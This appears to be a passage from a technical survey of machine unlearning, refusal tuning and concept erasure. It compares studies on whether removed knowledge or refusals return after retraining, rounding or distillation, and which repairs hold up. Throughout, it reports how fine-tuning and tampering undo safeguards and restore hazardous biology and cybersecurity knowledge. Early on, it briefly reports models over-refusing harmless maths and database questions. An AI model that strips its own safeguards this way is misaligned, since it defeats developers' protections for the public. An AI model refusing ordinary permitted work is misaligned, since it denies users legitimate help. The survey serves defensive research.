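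Results were much better on technical questions, where refusals fell from 95.8% to 1.0% for school maths problems and from 99.1% to 5.4% for database questions. But it's strange that a model trained on thousands of ordinary questions refused nearly all school maths, so the comparison may have been too easy.

Adding training examples is sometimes not enough. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* adds a stage before refusal training that separates the model's activations for harmful requests from those for harmless requests that sound alarming. On one benchmark of such harmless requests, Llama 3 answered 59% after ordinary refusal training. Adding 250 similar requests to the training data left this at 59%, but using the same 250 in the separate stage raised it to 85%. Safety was 93% after ordinary training and 91% with either addition. The separate stage also reduced some general knowledge, including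 a drop from 45% to 39% on one set of science questions.

This kind of separation would count as damage under the image theorem because it moves the activations for harmless requests, but here it made the model more useful. Overlap in the original model is therefore not always a permanent limit, although removing it can harm other knowledge.

Developers also can't use better data to decide where the boundary between forgetting and keeping belongs. Hu and colleagues ask whether a model that has unlearned bioweapons should say if Botox is an appropriate treatment for migraines. This is an ordinary medical question, but Botox contains botulinum toxin, which can also be used as a weapon. Nobody can score an answer as leakage, or a failure to answer as damage, until the developer decides whether the question belongs in the forget set or the retain set.

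## Does the objective cause the weakness, or do the starting weights?

The four methods have more in common than a two-part objective. They all start from a model that has already learned the target, and that alone might explain why the target comes back so easily. There are four main suspects:

- The forget term may be poor. It may make the old answers unlikely without making the model behave like one that never knew them. A better forget term would then solve the problem.
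- The retain term may hold the model near its old weights, which contain the target. Dropping the retain term, or forcing the weights further away, would then make recovery harder.
- Training may act on the outputs alone and leave the inside of the model much as it was. Any model trained on outputs would then have the weakness, whatever weights it started from.
- The starting weights may hold the target, and training may change only as much of them as it must. The same training would then be safe in a model that started without the target.

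An oracle model can help test most of these suspected causes at once. Researchers train two models to copy the oracle's outputs, which is the best result a forget term can aim for. One model starts from trained weights that hold the target, and the other starts from random weights. Researchers then train both on the target. The table gives the relearning speed expected under each suspected cause.

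| Suspected cause | Copy that started from trained weights | Copy that started from random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Poor forget term | Slow | Slow |
| Retain term | Fast | Slow |
| Training on outputs alone | Fast | Fast |
| Starting weights | Fast | Slow |

### Same outputs, different starting points

Lee and colleagues ran this experiment. Their bilingual model relearned Korean quickly despite copying the English-only oracle, but a randomly initialised model that copied the same oracle learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same contrast in arithmetic, where the models had to keep addition and subtraction but lose multiplication and division. They retrained every model with several step sizes and compared the fastest recoveries, so the result doesn't depend on a single step size.

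A better forget term can't fix the problem by itself, because even training the model to copy the oracle's outputs didn't fix it. Training on outputs can't be the whole cause either, because the randomly initialised model was also trained only on outputs. It may still contribute, since it leaves in place any old knowledge that doesn't affect those outputs.

A model with two weights shows how identical outputs can hide a difference. Let its output on the target be the product ab, where a stands for stored knowledge and b for access to it. The output is 0 whenever b = 0, whether a is 1 (knowledge intact) or 0.1 (knowledge mostly gone). Now retrain both versions towards an output of 1, using the loss (ab − 1)². The gradient for b is

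2(ab − 1)a

which is −2 when a = 1 and −0.2 when a = 0.1. After one step of size 0.1, b has risen to 0.2 in the model with its knowledge intact and to 0.02 in the other. Their outputs are 0.2 and 0.002, a hundredfold difference between models that behaved identically a moment earlier.

The experiment can't show whether the retain term or the starting weights cause the weakness, because either would produce the same two results. The language models also had only 100 million parameters, and half of their pretraining text was in Korean, a larger share than most real targets take up.

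### Fine-tuning without a forget term

Ordinary fine-tuning has the same weakness without the two-part objective, which suggests that the objective isn't the cause. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) argues that fine-tuning usually adds a "wrapper", a small change on top of an ability that stays intact.

Jain and colleagues trained a small transformer mainly to count the letter a in strings of letters, then fine-tuned it to count b. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could count a and add one. When the fine-tuning used small steps, removing 5 to 15 neurons was enough to restore the model's ability to count a. The fine-tuning objective had not penalised that ability, but the number of a's was no longer the right answer. The neurons were chosen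 by their effect on the old task, but deleting so few could hardly have taught the model to count.

The wrapper account has limits. In a related experiment, larger steps changed what the model attended to, as long as the data didn't let the model use its old ability as a shortcut.

They also trained small language models to write children's stories, fine-tuned them to leave out plot twists, and then trained them to write twists again. Their control had seen no stories with twists in pretraining. Two of the fine-tuned models began this last stage with twists in 12% of their stories, the same as the control. After 30 steps, those two wrote twists in 56% and 44% of their stories, and the control in 31%. Most of these percentages look like counts out of 16 stories, so the gap between 44% and 31% may be only two stories. The loss curves are more convincing, because the fine-tuned models' loss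 fell within 30 to 300 steps to a level that the controls never reached.

### Copying an unlearned model into new weights

Developers rarely have an oracle to copy, but they can copy an unlearned model. Lee and colleagues took models that had unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt, which pushes predictions on the forget set towards equal probabilities. They then distilled these models by training randomly initialised ones to reproduce their outputs. The copies relearned the target much more slowly than the originals, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data.

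Distillation works because the copy is trained on the unlearned model's outputs, which don't reveal the target knowledge. The result is therefore limited by how well the unlearned model suppresses that knowledge. In the arithmetic test, the RMU model scored 62% on the skills it should have kept, compared with 80% for the MaxEnt model, and 6.8% on the skills it should have lost, compared with 1.3%. The RMU model's copy was also less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt model's copy.

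Distilling into random weights means training a whole new model. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper version called UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

θ_damaged = (1 − α)θ_unlearned + αβN

where N is random noise, α sets how much of the old weights to give up, and β scales the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a noise value of 0.3 give 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.06 × 0.3 = 0.338. Almost all of the change comes from shrinking the weight. Varying β made little difference in most tests, and shrinking alone also worked.

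Larger values of α made the target harder to relearn, but the model took longer to repair. For Korean, α = 0.2 helped noticeably, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. This is consistent with the old weights carrying the target, since the models that kept less of them also recovered less. But the more damaged models also went through more distillation, so the damage may not account for all of the added resistance to relearning.

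At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60% to 80% of the computing power that retraining takes and required labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data. Ordinary unlearning takes far less computing power, since it needs only a short fine-tuning run.

The results were less impressive on a model that Lee and colleagues hadn't built themselves. UNDO made the two-billion-weight Gemma 2 more resistant to relearning WMDP's biology and cybersecurity, but the model's MMLU score was 4.88% lower on average. Other methods had a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they repaired the model too briefly, on data amounting to 0.015% of the original corpus.

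*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* (2026) uses a related idea, repeatedly blending the weights with random ones. If each blend keeps 90% of the current weights, about 35% of the original remains after ten blends, ignoring any training in between.

### How far do the weights move?

If a model relearns quickly because it has stayed near its old weights, distance from those weights should predict how well it resists relearning. *From Dormant to Deleted* (Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues, 2025) tested this on image classifiers small enough to retrain from scratch. In the main experiment, a network had to forget 500 unusual pictures of aeroplanes. The experiment used unusual ones because a network can usually recognise a typical aeroplane picture that it wasn't trained on.

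After unlearning, the networks classified about half of the forgotten pictures correctly, as did a network retrained without them. Siddiqui and colleagues then trained the unlearned networks on the retain set alone. With several methods, including circuit breaking, accuracy on the forgotten pictures rose to nearly 100%, while the retrained network stayed at about 50%. This training included none of the forgotten pictures, so the networks must have kept what they had learned from them. Accuracy recovered slightly less when the researchers used unseen pictures instead of the retain set.

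The models that relearned the forgotten material most easily were those whose weights had moved least during unlearning. The distance moved was ‖θ_u − θ₀‖, the square root of the summed squared differences between the original weights θ₀ and the unlearned weights θ_u.

Their other predictor was linear mode connectivity, which tests blends of two models:

θ(t) = (1 − t)θ₀ + tθ_u, with t between 0 and 1

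Two models are linearly connected if accuracy stays high for every t, and separated by a barrier if it collapses somewhere in between. Siddiqui and colleagues found a barrier between the original network and the retrained one, but none between the original and the networks that relearned most easily. Distance from the original weights predicted resistance to relearning better than the presence of a barrier did. One of their own methods created a large barrier while moving the weights little, and it resisted relearning less well than methods that moved the weights far.

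These results are also evidence against the retain term as a cause. Several of the more resistant methods had no forget term at all. One added random noise to every weight and then trained on the retain set. Another trained on the retain set with a penalty on large weights. Without the penalty, training on the retain set failed to make the network forget in the first place. So a network trained with a retain term can forget durably if something else moves the weights. But moving the weights appears to reduce accuracy, since the most resistant networks were also the least accurate on new pictures.

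The distance a model's weights move can mislead, since random damage also moves them far. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distance Is Not Enough* that which weights move matters more. Training on retain data can't change a weight whose input is zero on that data, so forgetting that comes from changes to such weights should survive that training.

Their score rewards changes to weights that matter for the forget set and penalises changes to those that matter for the retain set:

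score = cosine(F, D) − cosine(R, D)

D contains the squared changes to the weights. F contains each weight's importance for forgetting, calculated as its size times the ratio of its typical input on forget data to its typical input on retain data. R is calculated the same way, but with the ratio inverted. Across 30 unlearned versions of Llama 3.2, the score's rank correlation with later relearning was −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance. A correlation of −1 would mean a perfect ranking.

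This is less decisive than it looks, because the score mainly separates methods that delete selected weights from methods that change almost all of them a little. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that it distinguishes poorly among the latter. For the smaller Llama, their published averages show the reverse of the expected relationship. Among gradient ascent, gradient difference, NPO and RMU, the score was lowest for NPO, which relearned least, and highest for RMU, which relearned most.

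The evidence from connectivity is also mixed in language models. Cheng and Amiri (2026), in *Understanding Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Mode Connectivity*, blended unlearned models with retrained ones and found that forgetting changed abruptly as the blend shifted for every method except NPO. They take this to mean that NPO works more like retraining. Yet when they fine-tuned an NPO model on Wikipedia text, its forgotten cybersecurity knowledge came back quickly, so resembling a retrained model in this way doesn't prevent forgotten knowledge from returning.

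When an original model was blended with its unlearned version, the blend lost word-for-word memory of a text before it lost knowledge of the content as the share of the unlearned version increased. Cheng and Amiri describe this as suppressing first and unlearning later. But the blends combine two finished models, so training may not have gone through these stages in that order.

### Recovery by rounding

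People often round a model's weights to save memory, a step called quantization. Rounding to the nearest tenth turns both 0.52 and 0.54 into 0.5, so if unlearning had moved a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, rounding would erase the change. The usual rule for N bits is

rounded w = Δ × round(w/Δ), where Δ = (largest weight in the group) / 2^(N−1)

If the largest weight is 0.8, the spacing Δ is 0.1 with four bits and 0.00625 with eight. With eight bits, the two weights round to about 0.519 and 0.538 and remain distinct. A small change can survive four-bit rounding if it crosses a rounding boundary, as a move from 0.54 to 0.56 does. A change of 0.02 would cross one for about one weight in five.

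*Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested this on models that had unlearned news articles or the Harry Potter novels. On average, models unlearned using methods with a retain term kept 21% of the target knowledge, and 83% after four-bit rounding. The table shows results for the novels. The text scores measure how closely a model's continuation of a passage matches the book, and the last column covers related material that the model should have kept.

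| Model | Novel text, unrounded | Novel text, 8-bit | Novel text, 4-bit | Retain questions, unrounded → 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.8 | 99.0 | 85.3 | 66.9 → 50.5 |
| Retrained without the novels | 14.3 | – | 13.6 | 74.5 → 62.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Gradient difference | 0.0 | 0.8 | 17.9 | 44.2 → 51.9 |
| NPO | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 | 0.0 → 17.8 |
| NPO with retain loss | 0.4 | 0.9 | 66.0 | 58.6 → 53.2 |
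| NPO with a penalty for departing from the original on retain data | 12.4 | 11.7 | 70.9 | 35.1 → 50.4 |

This is unusually clean evidence of suppression, because the text must already have been in the unlearned weights. Rounding to the nearest value uses no training data, so it can't have taught the models any Harry Potter, and it recovered nothing from the retrained model.

Zhang and colleagues blame the weakness on small training steps combined with a retain term, which together keep the changes to the weights tiny. In the table, the least forgotten knowledge came back under the two methods without a retain term, which seems to fit this explanation. But those two methods had also wrecked the model, so their results don't show what durable forgetting looks like.

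A fix called SURE gives a better test. It keeps the retain term but takes larger steps, and it changes only the parts of the model with the largest forget gradients. With SURE, the gradient difference model reproduced none of the novels' text before or after rounding, so small steps seem to matter more than the retain term. The extra movement again did damage, lowering the model's score on a test of truthfulness from 35.1 to 0.2. NPO with SURE avoided that drop and also reproduced no text, but it scored 46.1 on the retain questions, compared with 57.0 without SURE.

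Surviving rounding doesn't prove that anything is gone. Siddiqui and colleagues rounded their unlearned image classifiers too, and the forgotten pictures didn't come back before the networks broke down. But training the same networks on the retain set easily brought the pictures back. Siddiqui and colleagues suggest that language models, which have far more weights, can forget through smaller changes to each one.

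### One inhibitor or several?

Deeb and Roger found that retraining on some forgotten facts brings back others. *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning* (Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that ordinary unlearning builds a single inhibitor that suppresses the whole forget set, so retraining on any part of the set switches off the inhibitor for all of it.

One test of this used a simple classifier trained to tell clusters of points on a plane from a scattered background. The clusters formed three groups. The classifier had to forget groups A and B, by treating them as background, and keep recognising group R. Each of its 144 main weights controls a patch of the plane, so neighbouring clusters share weights.

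Ordinary unlearning trains the model to forget A and B together. Layered unlearning first trains it to forget A while retaining B, and then to forget both. The table gives the classifier's accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

| | Ordinary unlearning | Layered unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on A after unlearning | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy on A after relearning B | 0.93 | 0.30 |
| Accuracy on B after relearning A | 0.93 | 0.96 |

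Layering protected A from training on B but gave B no protection from training on A. A model with three weights shows how the order can produce this one-way barrier. Let the model recognise a group when its score is above zero:

score of A = 2 + s + a

score of B = 2 + s + b

The weight s is shared, and all three weights start at 0. Forgetting lowers a score to −1 or below, and relearning raises it to 2. In both cases, training makes the smallest change to the weights that achieves this, measured by the sum of squared changes.

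Lowering both scores together moves s to −2 and a and b to −1. The shared weight, s, changes the most because it contributes to both groups' scores. Relearning B then adds 1.5 to both s and b. The rise in s lifts A's score from −1 to 0.5, so the model recognises A again even though it was retrained only on B.

In the layered version, lowering A while holding B at 2 gives s = −1, a = −2 and b = 1, so the model now has a strong inhibitor for A alone. Lowering B to −1 then reduces s and b by 1.5 each, which also lowers A to −2.5. When the model relearns B, A rises only to −1 and stays forgotten. If it relearns A instead, B's score rises to 1.25 and B returns.

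The small model also suggests that layering helps partly because it pushes A down twice. Ordinary unlearning that lowered both scores to −2.5 would also keep A forgotten after B returned, with a score of −0.25. Accuracy doesn't measure this difference in depth, since scores of −1 and −2.5 both count as forgotten. A fair comparison would match how strongly each method suppresses A.

Qian and colleagues next trained a one-layer transformer on sequences of three symbols and had it forget what tends to follow two of them. Relearning one raised accuracy on the other by 0.43 on average after ordinary unlearning and by 0.17 after the layered version. This time the barrier worked in both directions. A model without an attention layer showed little or no such recovery, which fits the idea that the shared inhibitor is in attention.

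They then tried the method on Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion weights, using RMU and a variant of NPO on exam questions, dates of events and WMDP. With three groups and RMU, retraining on the middle group brought back the last but not the first. The benefit was weaker with the NPO variant, and also when the retraining used ordinary text about the subject instead of multiple-choice questions. For layered RMU, switching to text raised recovery by another 10% on average when they trained on later groups and tested on earlier ones.

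These results suggest that the starting weights don't fully explain the weakness. All the models in each comparison started from the same weights, but the order of training changed how much forgotten material came back. The starting weights supply what can be recovered, while the training determines whether a single intervention can recover all of it. In language models, the inhibitors remain a hypothesis, which Qian and colleagues inferred from patterns of recovery.

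### Models that never learned the target

The most direct way to get starting weights without the target is to keep it out of the pretraining data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights after filtering out text about dangerous biology. Their strictest filter removed about 8% to 9% of documents. On unrelated subjects, the models did as well as one trained on unfiltered data.

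O'Brien and colleagues then trained the filtered models on the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times what safeguards added after pretraining had withstood. To measure knowledge rather than test-taking skill, the researchers dropped WMDP questions that other language models could answer from the options alone. Always picking the longest option scores 46% on the original test.

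Their experiments also apply one objective to different starting weights, as Lee and colleagues did with small models. Circuit breaking on the unfiltered model wore off quickly, even when the later training used only Wikipedia text. Circuit breaking on a filtered model left it at least about as resistant to such training as filtering alone. The same two-part objective therefore produced fragile forgetting only in the model that had learned the target.

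The filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous information well when given a passage containing the answer, presumably because they understood ordinary biology. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, so suppression can stop a model from using information it didn't learn in training. But no combination of defences withstood further training and a supplied passage together.

### Which of the four methods have these tests covered?

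In machine unlearning, the evidence best supports the starting weights as the source of what comes back. Experiments with oracle matching, distillation and filtering all support this, in models from 100 million to 6.9 billion parameters. A retain term is neither necessary nor sufficient for easy recovery. Deeb and Roger recovered facts after unlearning without one, and methods that used one resisted recovery when they moved the weights far enough. Small weight changes and a shared inhibitor remain plausible reasons for such quick recovery.

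Refusal tuning differs because it targets a willingness to comply. O'Brien and colleagues examined another team's models, whose pretraining data had been filtered for toxic and harmful text, and found that the filtered models didn't consistently resist fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones. They suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from few documents, but not for tendencies that a model can pick up from almost any text. If so, developers may be unable to produce starting weights that lack the willingness to comply.

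*UNO* (2025) provides contrary evidence for concept erasure. It retrained unlearned image generators on 20 pictures of what they had forgotten. On handwritten digits, every unlearned model then produced fewer of the forgotten digits than an oracle given the same training. The concept erasure method of Gandikota and colleagues was particularly resistant to relearning. However, this came from a single run, and the results varied sharply between datasets. A model can also fall behind an oracle because unlearning made it harder to train. The finding conflicts with the rapid recovery of erased celebrities and objects in Stable Diffusion.

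None of these experiments varies the starting weights for model editing. Masks that reverse thousands of edits suggest that the old answers remain in the edited weights, but a proper test requires comparison with a model that never learned them. A researcher could pretrain two small models, one on data that includes a set of facts and one on data that omits them, make the same edits to both, and apply a mask trained on other edits. If the old answers return only in the model that learned them, they came from the starting weights.

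## Do repairs for one method work for the others?

If the four methods share a weakness, a repair for one of them should also help the others. Researchers have rarely tested this. Ssiuu and UNDO were tested only on unlearning, and SHACE only on image generators. Filtering the pretraining data has been tested more widely, but it protected models against relearning precise facts much better than it protected refusals.

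Most repairs change how the developer trains the model to forget. The developer can search for weights at which the forgetting survives a small disturbance, make the change in a less exposed part of the activations, or simulate an attacker's retraining during training. A developer who controls later training can also restrict it.

### Forgetting that survives a small disturbance

Relearning begins with small changes to the weights, so forgetting should last longer if small changes do little to undo it. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025) applies this idea to unlearning through sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a general training technique. With θ for the weights and δ for a change no longer than ρ, the objective is

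minimise [the largest value of forget term(θ + δ)] + α × retain term(θ)

SAM estimates the worst δ by taking a step of length ρ up the gradient of the forget term. It then computes the gradient at that point and applies it to the original weights. The forget term therefore needs two gradient calculations per step instead of one. If the forget and retain terms normally take equal compute, each training step takes about 50% more.

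Suppose a model has one weight, w, and can forget at w = 1 or w = 3. The forget term is 50(w − 1)² near w = 1 and 0.1 + 0.5(w − 3)² near w = 3. Ordinary training minimizes the term itself, which gives w = 1, where the term is 0 instead of 0.1. But shifting w by 0.1 raises the term to 0.5 near w = 1 and only to 0.105 near w = 3. SAM with ρ = 0.1 minimizes the highest value within that distance, so it gives w = 3. This protection is limited because anyone retraining the model can move the weights much further than ρ.

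Xiao and colleagues tested SAM on Llama 3.1 by measuring held-out recovery and found that it hardly helped NPO. The model originally scored 57.6% on cybersecurity. After unlearning and retraining, it scored 57.1% without SAM and 57.7% with it. In biology, the original score was 64.0%, and SAM lowered the score after retraining from 66.7% to 61.9%, so the model still regained nearly all it had lost.

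### Moving the change to minor directions

Xiao and colleagues' own repair depends on where in the activations unlearning takes effect. They applied principal component analysis to the outputs of the feed-forward layers and found that a few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation. Unlearning changed the activations mainly along these directions, and retraining often reversed over 90% of that change. It reversed much less along the minor directions. Their simplified theory gives

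share reversed along a direction ≈ 1 − exp(−cσ²T)

where σ² is the variation along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps and c is a constant. If c is 0.1, then 30 steps reverse 95% of the change along a direction with σ² = 1, but only 3% where σ² = 0.01.

Minor component unlearning (MCU) therefore subtracts the dominant directions from an activation h before calculating the forget term:

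P(h) = h − Σ (h·v)v

The sum runs over the direction of the average activation and a chosen number of dominant directions, each represented by a vector v of length 1. Xiao and colleagues got their best results with MCU by adding it to MLP Breaking, which pushes feed-forward outputs towards right angles with their original values, much as circuit breaking does. Suppose an original output is (10, 1), whose first entry lies along the dominant direction. MLP Breaking alone pushes ten times as hard on the first entry as on the second, but with MCU it pushes only on the second.

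They also combined MCU with CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), an earlier technique that filters dominant directions out of each weight update instead of out of the loss. The table gives accuracy on the held-out questions before and after retraining. For the cybersecurity models, it also gives general knowledge scores (MMLU) before retraining.

| Method | Cybersecurity | Biology | MMLU |
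|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6% | 64.0% | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3% → 55.8% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 61.8% |
| With MCU | 26.0% → 52.0% | 29.1% → 57.5% | 60.4% |
| With SAM | 25.6% → 47.4% | 21.8% → 48.5% | 58.0% |
| With CIR | 20.2% → 37.2% | 22.1% → 29.7% | 65.0% |
| With CIR and MCU | 25.9% → 31.6% | 22.8% → 26.4% | 64.7% |
| With CIR and SAM | 26.2% → 28.5% | 25.9% → 31.4% | 65.3% |

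CIR accounts for most of the improvement, and MCU does little without it. Xiao and colleagues conclude that MCU is more reliable than SAM, but their full results don't clearly support this. They added each technique separately to the same method in 12 cases, and accuracy after retraining was lower with SAM in six and with MCU in the other six. The figures for MLP Breaking with SAM are also identical for cybersecurity and for dates of events, which looks like a copying error.

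The best evidence for this explanation is a control on the cybersecurity questions. Removing 32 random directions left accuracy after retraining at 37.6%, about the same as with no removal, while removing the dominant ones lowered it to 31.6%. The choice of directions therefore matters for MCU, whereas SHACE protected erased concepts from ordinary fine-tuning about as well with randomly chosen heads as with selected ones. But MCU is sensitive to its settings. In biology, removing only two directions made the result worse, with accuracy after retraining at 36.7%, compared with 29.7% without MCU.

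MCU also helped on two other language models, Gemma 2 and Qwen3. Adding it to MLP Breaking with CIR lowered their post-retraining accuracy on hazardous knowledge by 5 to 10 percentage points. But all these experiments concern unlearning. Refusal would be easy to test next, because the same projection would fit into circuit breaking's forget term with little change.

### Rehearsing the attack

Tamper-resistant training (TAR), which Tamirisa and colleagues proposed in 2024, simulates an attack at each stage of unlearning. It copies the model, fine-tunes the copy to bring the target back, and measures how well the copy then performs. It changes the original model so that the next attacked copy will do worse, while a retain term protects other behaviour:

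minimise average over simulated attacks of [forget term(θ after the attack)] + α × retain term(θ)

The two-weight model shows why this could help. Its output on the target is ab, where a is stored knowledge and b is access to it. When b = 0, the output is zero whatever the value of a, so an ordinary forget term does not reduce a. But a smaller a makes relearning slower, so an objective that includes the simulated retraining favors a smaller a.

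The rehearsal takes a lot of compute. If each simulated attack takes 50 steps, every real training step requires more than 50 gradient calculations. The rehearsal also covers only the attacks the developer thought of, so a different kind of fine-tuning might still succeed.

TAR is one of the few repairs that researchers have applied to two of the four methods. Che and colleagues tested two versions built from Llama 3, one that unlearned hazardous biology and one that refused harmful requests. The unlearning version resisted relearning far better than the other unlearning methods did, but tampering made the refusal version comply. This suggests that the benefit doesn't fully carry over, although the two experiments used different measures.

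In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed meta-unlearning, a counterpart to TAR for image generators. They reasoned that related concepts the model keeps can help it relearn an erased one, as skin can help with nudity. They therefore add a term to the training objective that makes those related concepts break down if someone retrains the model on the erased one. The aim differs from TAR's because the developer accepts damage to the model after an attack.

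There is some evidence that simulating later fine-tuning during erasure, as ResAlign does, also helps the erasure survive harmless training. When researchers fine-tuned erased image generators to draw a particular dog, much less nudity returned with ResAlign than with Co-Erasing. But the two methods also differ in other ways, so a direct test would train the same erasure method with and without the simulated fine-tuning.

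### Three ways a test can flatter a repair

A damaged model can look robust because it can no longer answer anything, as several collapsed models did in the TRIAGE experiments. Che and colleagues' unlearning score shows how much this matters for TAR:

score = (fall in biology accuracy − fall in general ability) / (original biology accuracy − 0.25)

General ability is a weighted average, with conversation counting for half and two sets of exams for a quarter each. With TAR, biology accuracy fell by 0.42, but general ability fell by 0.38, mostly because the model had lost its fluency. TAR's score is therefore (0.42 − 0.38)/0.45, or about 0.09. Circuit breaking scored 0.96, but tampering restored most of the model's biology knowledge. Neither the score nor the relearning result is enough on its own to judge a repair.

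Comparing how much accuracy rises during retraining can also mislead when the starting accuracies differ. With CIR, MLP Breaking lowered cybersecurity accuracy to 20.2%, and retraining raised it by 17.0 points. With MCU added, accuracy started at 25.9% and rose by 5.7 points. The rise was 11.3 points smaller with MCU, but about half of that difference came from the higher start, and accuracy after retraining was only 5.6 points lower.

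Xiao and colleagues dealt with this by comparing versions that had forgotten to about the same degree. The last column gives the share of lost accuracy that retraining restored.

| Target and method | Unlearning steps | Before → after retraining | Share restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, without MCU | 96 | 23.6% → 38.9% | 45% |
| Cybersecurity, with MCU | 208 | 23.9% → 32.6% | 26% |
| Biology, without MCU | 154 | 23.2% → 29.6% | 16% |
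| Biology, with MCU | 231 | 22.8% → 25.4% | 6% |

MCU still does better, though it needed about twice as many unlearning steps for cybersecurity and one and a half times as many for biology. The held-out sets contain only about 41 and 29 questions, so the gains after retraining amount to two or three questions in the first and about one in the second.

The third problem is a weak relearning test. In the theory behind MCU, 30 steps of relearning reverse only 3% of the change along a minor direction, but 3,000 steps would reverse 95%. A short test could therefore make knowledge look removed when it would only take longer to relearn. Xiao and colleagues argue separately that more training wouldn't reconstruct the minor directions, because the effects of different examples on them cancel out. They also retrained for up to 100 passes through the data and reported the highest accuracy after smoothing,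 which makes their main test fairly demanding.

Their second attack is less convincing. It trains the unlearned model to match the original model's activations on part of the target. They describe it as strictly stronger than ordinary retraining, but it raised the MCU model's cybersecurity accuracy only to 28.7%, compared with 31.6% for ordinary retraining. It also requires a copy of the original model, which already has the knowledge the attack is meant to recover.

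### When both the new method and the baseline fail

Some methods withstand many tests but still fail when someone retrains them. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, set out to make unlearning more stable. Their forget term is

max(0, τ log V − H)

where H is the entropy of the model's next-word prediction, a measure of its uncertainty, and V is the number of possible tokens. With τ = 0.7 and 32,000 tokens, the term reaches zero once the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among about 1,400 tokens. Training then stops pushing on that word, which prevents the runaway forgetting of gradient ascent.

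BLADE also takes several training steps on the retain set before each forgetting step. If the retain loss still exceeds a limit, BLADE increases the penalty on that loss, then lowers the penalty only slowly. It trains only small added matrices and keeps the original weights frozen.

This works well in ordinary tests. On TOFU, methods were scored by the harmonic mean of general ability and two measures of forgetting. With a one-billion-weight Llama 3.2, BLADE scored at least 0.80 in all three settings, compared with 0.69 to 0.80 for PDU, an earlier method that also limits the retain loss. When Llama 2 had to unlearn four batches of news articles in succession, BLADE stayed stable, while PDU collapsed after the second. BLADE also largely resisted rewritten questions and jailbreaks.

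Relearning undid both BLADE and PDU. After one pass through the forget set, scores on TOFU fell by an average of 69% for BLADE and 61% for PDU. A 69% fall would take a score of 0.80 to about 0.25. To score that low with general ability still at 0.59, the model would have to give the forgotten answers a probability of about 0.8 and match their wording about as closely.

That is a clear failure as a defence, but it doesn't prove that the knowledge had survived unlearning, because the retraining data contained the forgotten answers and the experiment had no oracle for comparison. The experiment also used only one run per setting. BLADE's design gives better evidence of suppression, because switching off the added matrices restores the original model. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as an advantage.

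BLADE may stop as soon as it has forgotten just enough, which would leave no safety margin. The likely trade-off is that a bounded forget term prevents collapse but also stops before forgetting is deep. The difference between shallow and deep forgetting mattered in the small model of Layered Unlearning. One proposed repair is to add an adversarial objective, which would bring BLADE closer to TAR. BLADE already takes longer than PDU, from 1.1 times as long on one copyright test to over six times as long on one TOFU test, though it uses much less memory.

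### A repair that crossed into image generation

*Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay* includes the most direct test of transfer. It applies the same repair to unlearning in image classifiers and to concept erasure in Stable Diffusion. The aim is to maximise the relearning delay, which adds up how far the model's loss on the target remains above its best possible value during retraining:

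delay = Σ (loss after t retraining steps − lowest achievable loss)

If the excess loss starts at 1 and halves at every step, the delay is 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on, or 2. If it falls by a tenth at every step, the delay is 10. The method tries to increase this delay by combining gradient ascent on the forget set with the repeated blending of random weights:

new weights = k × old weights + (1 − k) × random weights − η × retain gradient + cη × forget gradient

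Here k sets how much of the old weights to keep, and c makes the forgetting steps smaller than the retaining ones. On image classifiers, the versions with random weights were slow to relearn the target and stayed close to a network retrained without it. In one test where the target was 30% of the training images, they differed from that network by under 3 percentage points on average, compared with 5 for fine-tuning on the retain set alone.

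In Stable Diffusion, the effect on relearning was the opposite. The researchers added the two components to ESD and SalUn, another erasure method, and used each to remove nudity. The first column measures how much pictures of unrelated objects differ from real ones. Lower is better in the first two columns, and higher is better in the last.

| Method | Harm to other pictures | Nudity | Relearning delay |
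|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.880 | 0.413 | 538.0 |
| With gradient ascent | 0.515 | 0.415 | 526.7 |
| With random weights | 0.510 | 0.224 | 524.1 |
| With both | 0.428 | 0.330 | 517.2 |
| SalUn | 1.938 | 0.500 | 530.4 |
| With gradient ascent | 0.627 | 0.337 | 523.8 |
| With random weights | 0.742 | 0.272 | 525.4 |
| With both | 0.350 | 0.250 | 506.5 |

Adding both components reduced nudity and preserved other pictures better, but it shortened the relearning delay by 4% to 5%. The paper attributes the faster relearning to Adam, the training algorithm used for Stable Diffusion, because the paper's theory assumes plain gradient descent.

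Damage may be another reason. Within each group of four methods, the more a method harmed other pictures, the longer its delay. A damaged model starts retraining with a higher loss, which adds to the delay even if it has forgotten nothing more. So the repair may not have made relearning easier in any useful sense, but it also didn't have the promised benefit in image generation.

### Moving the weights without changing the answers

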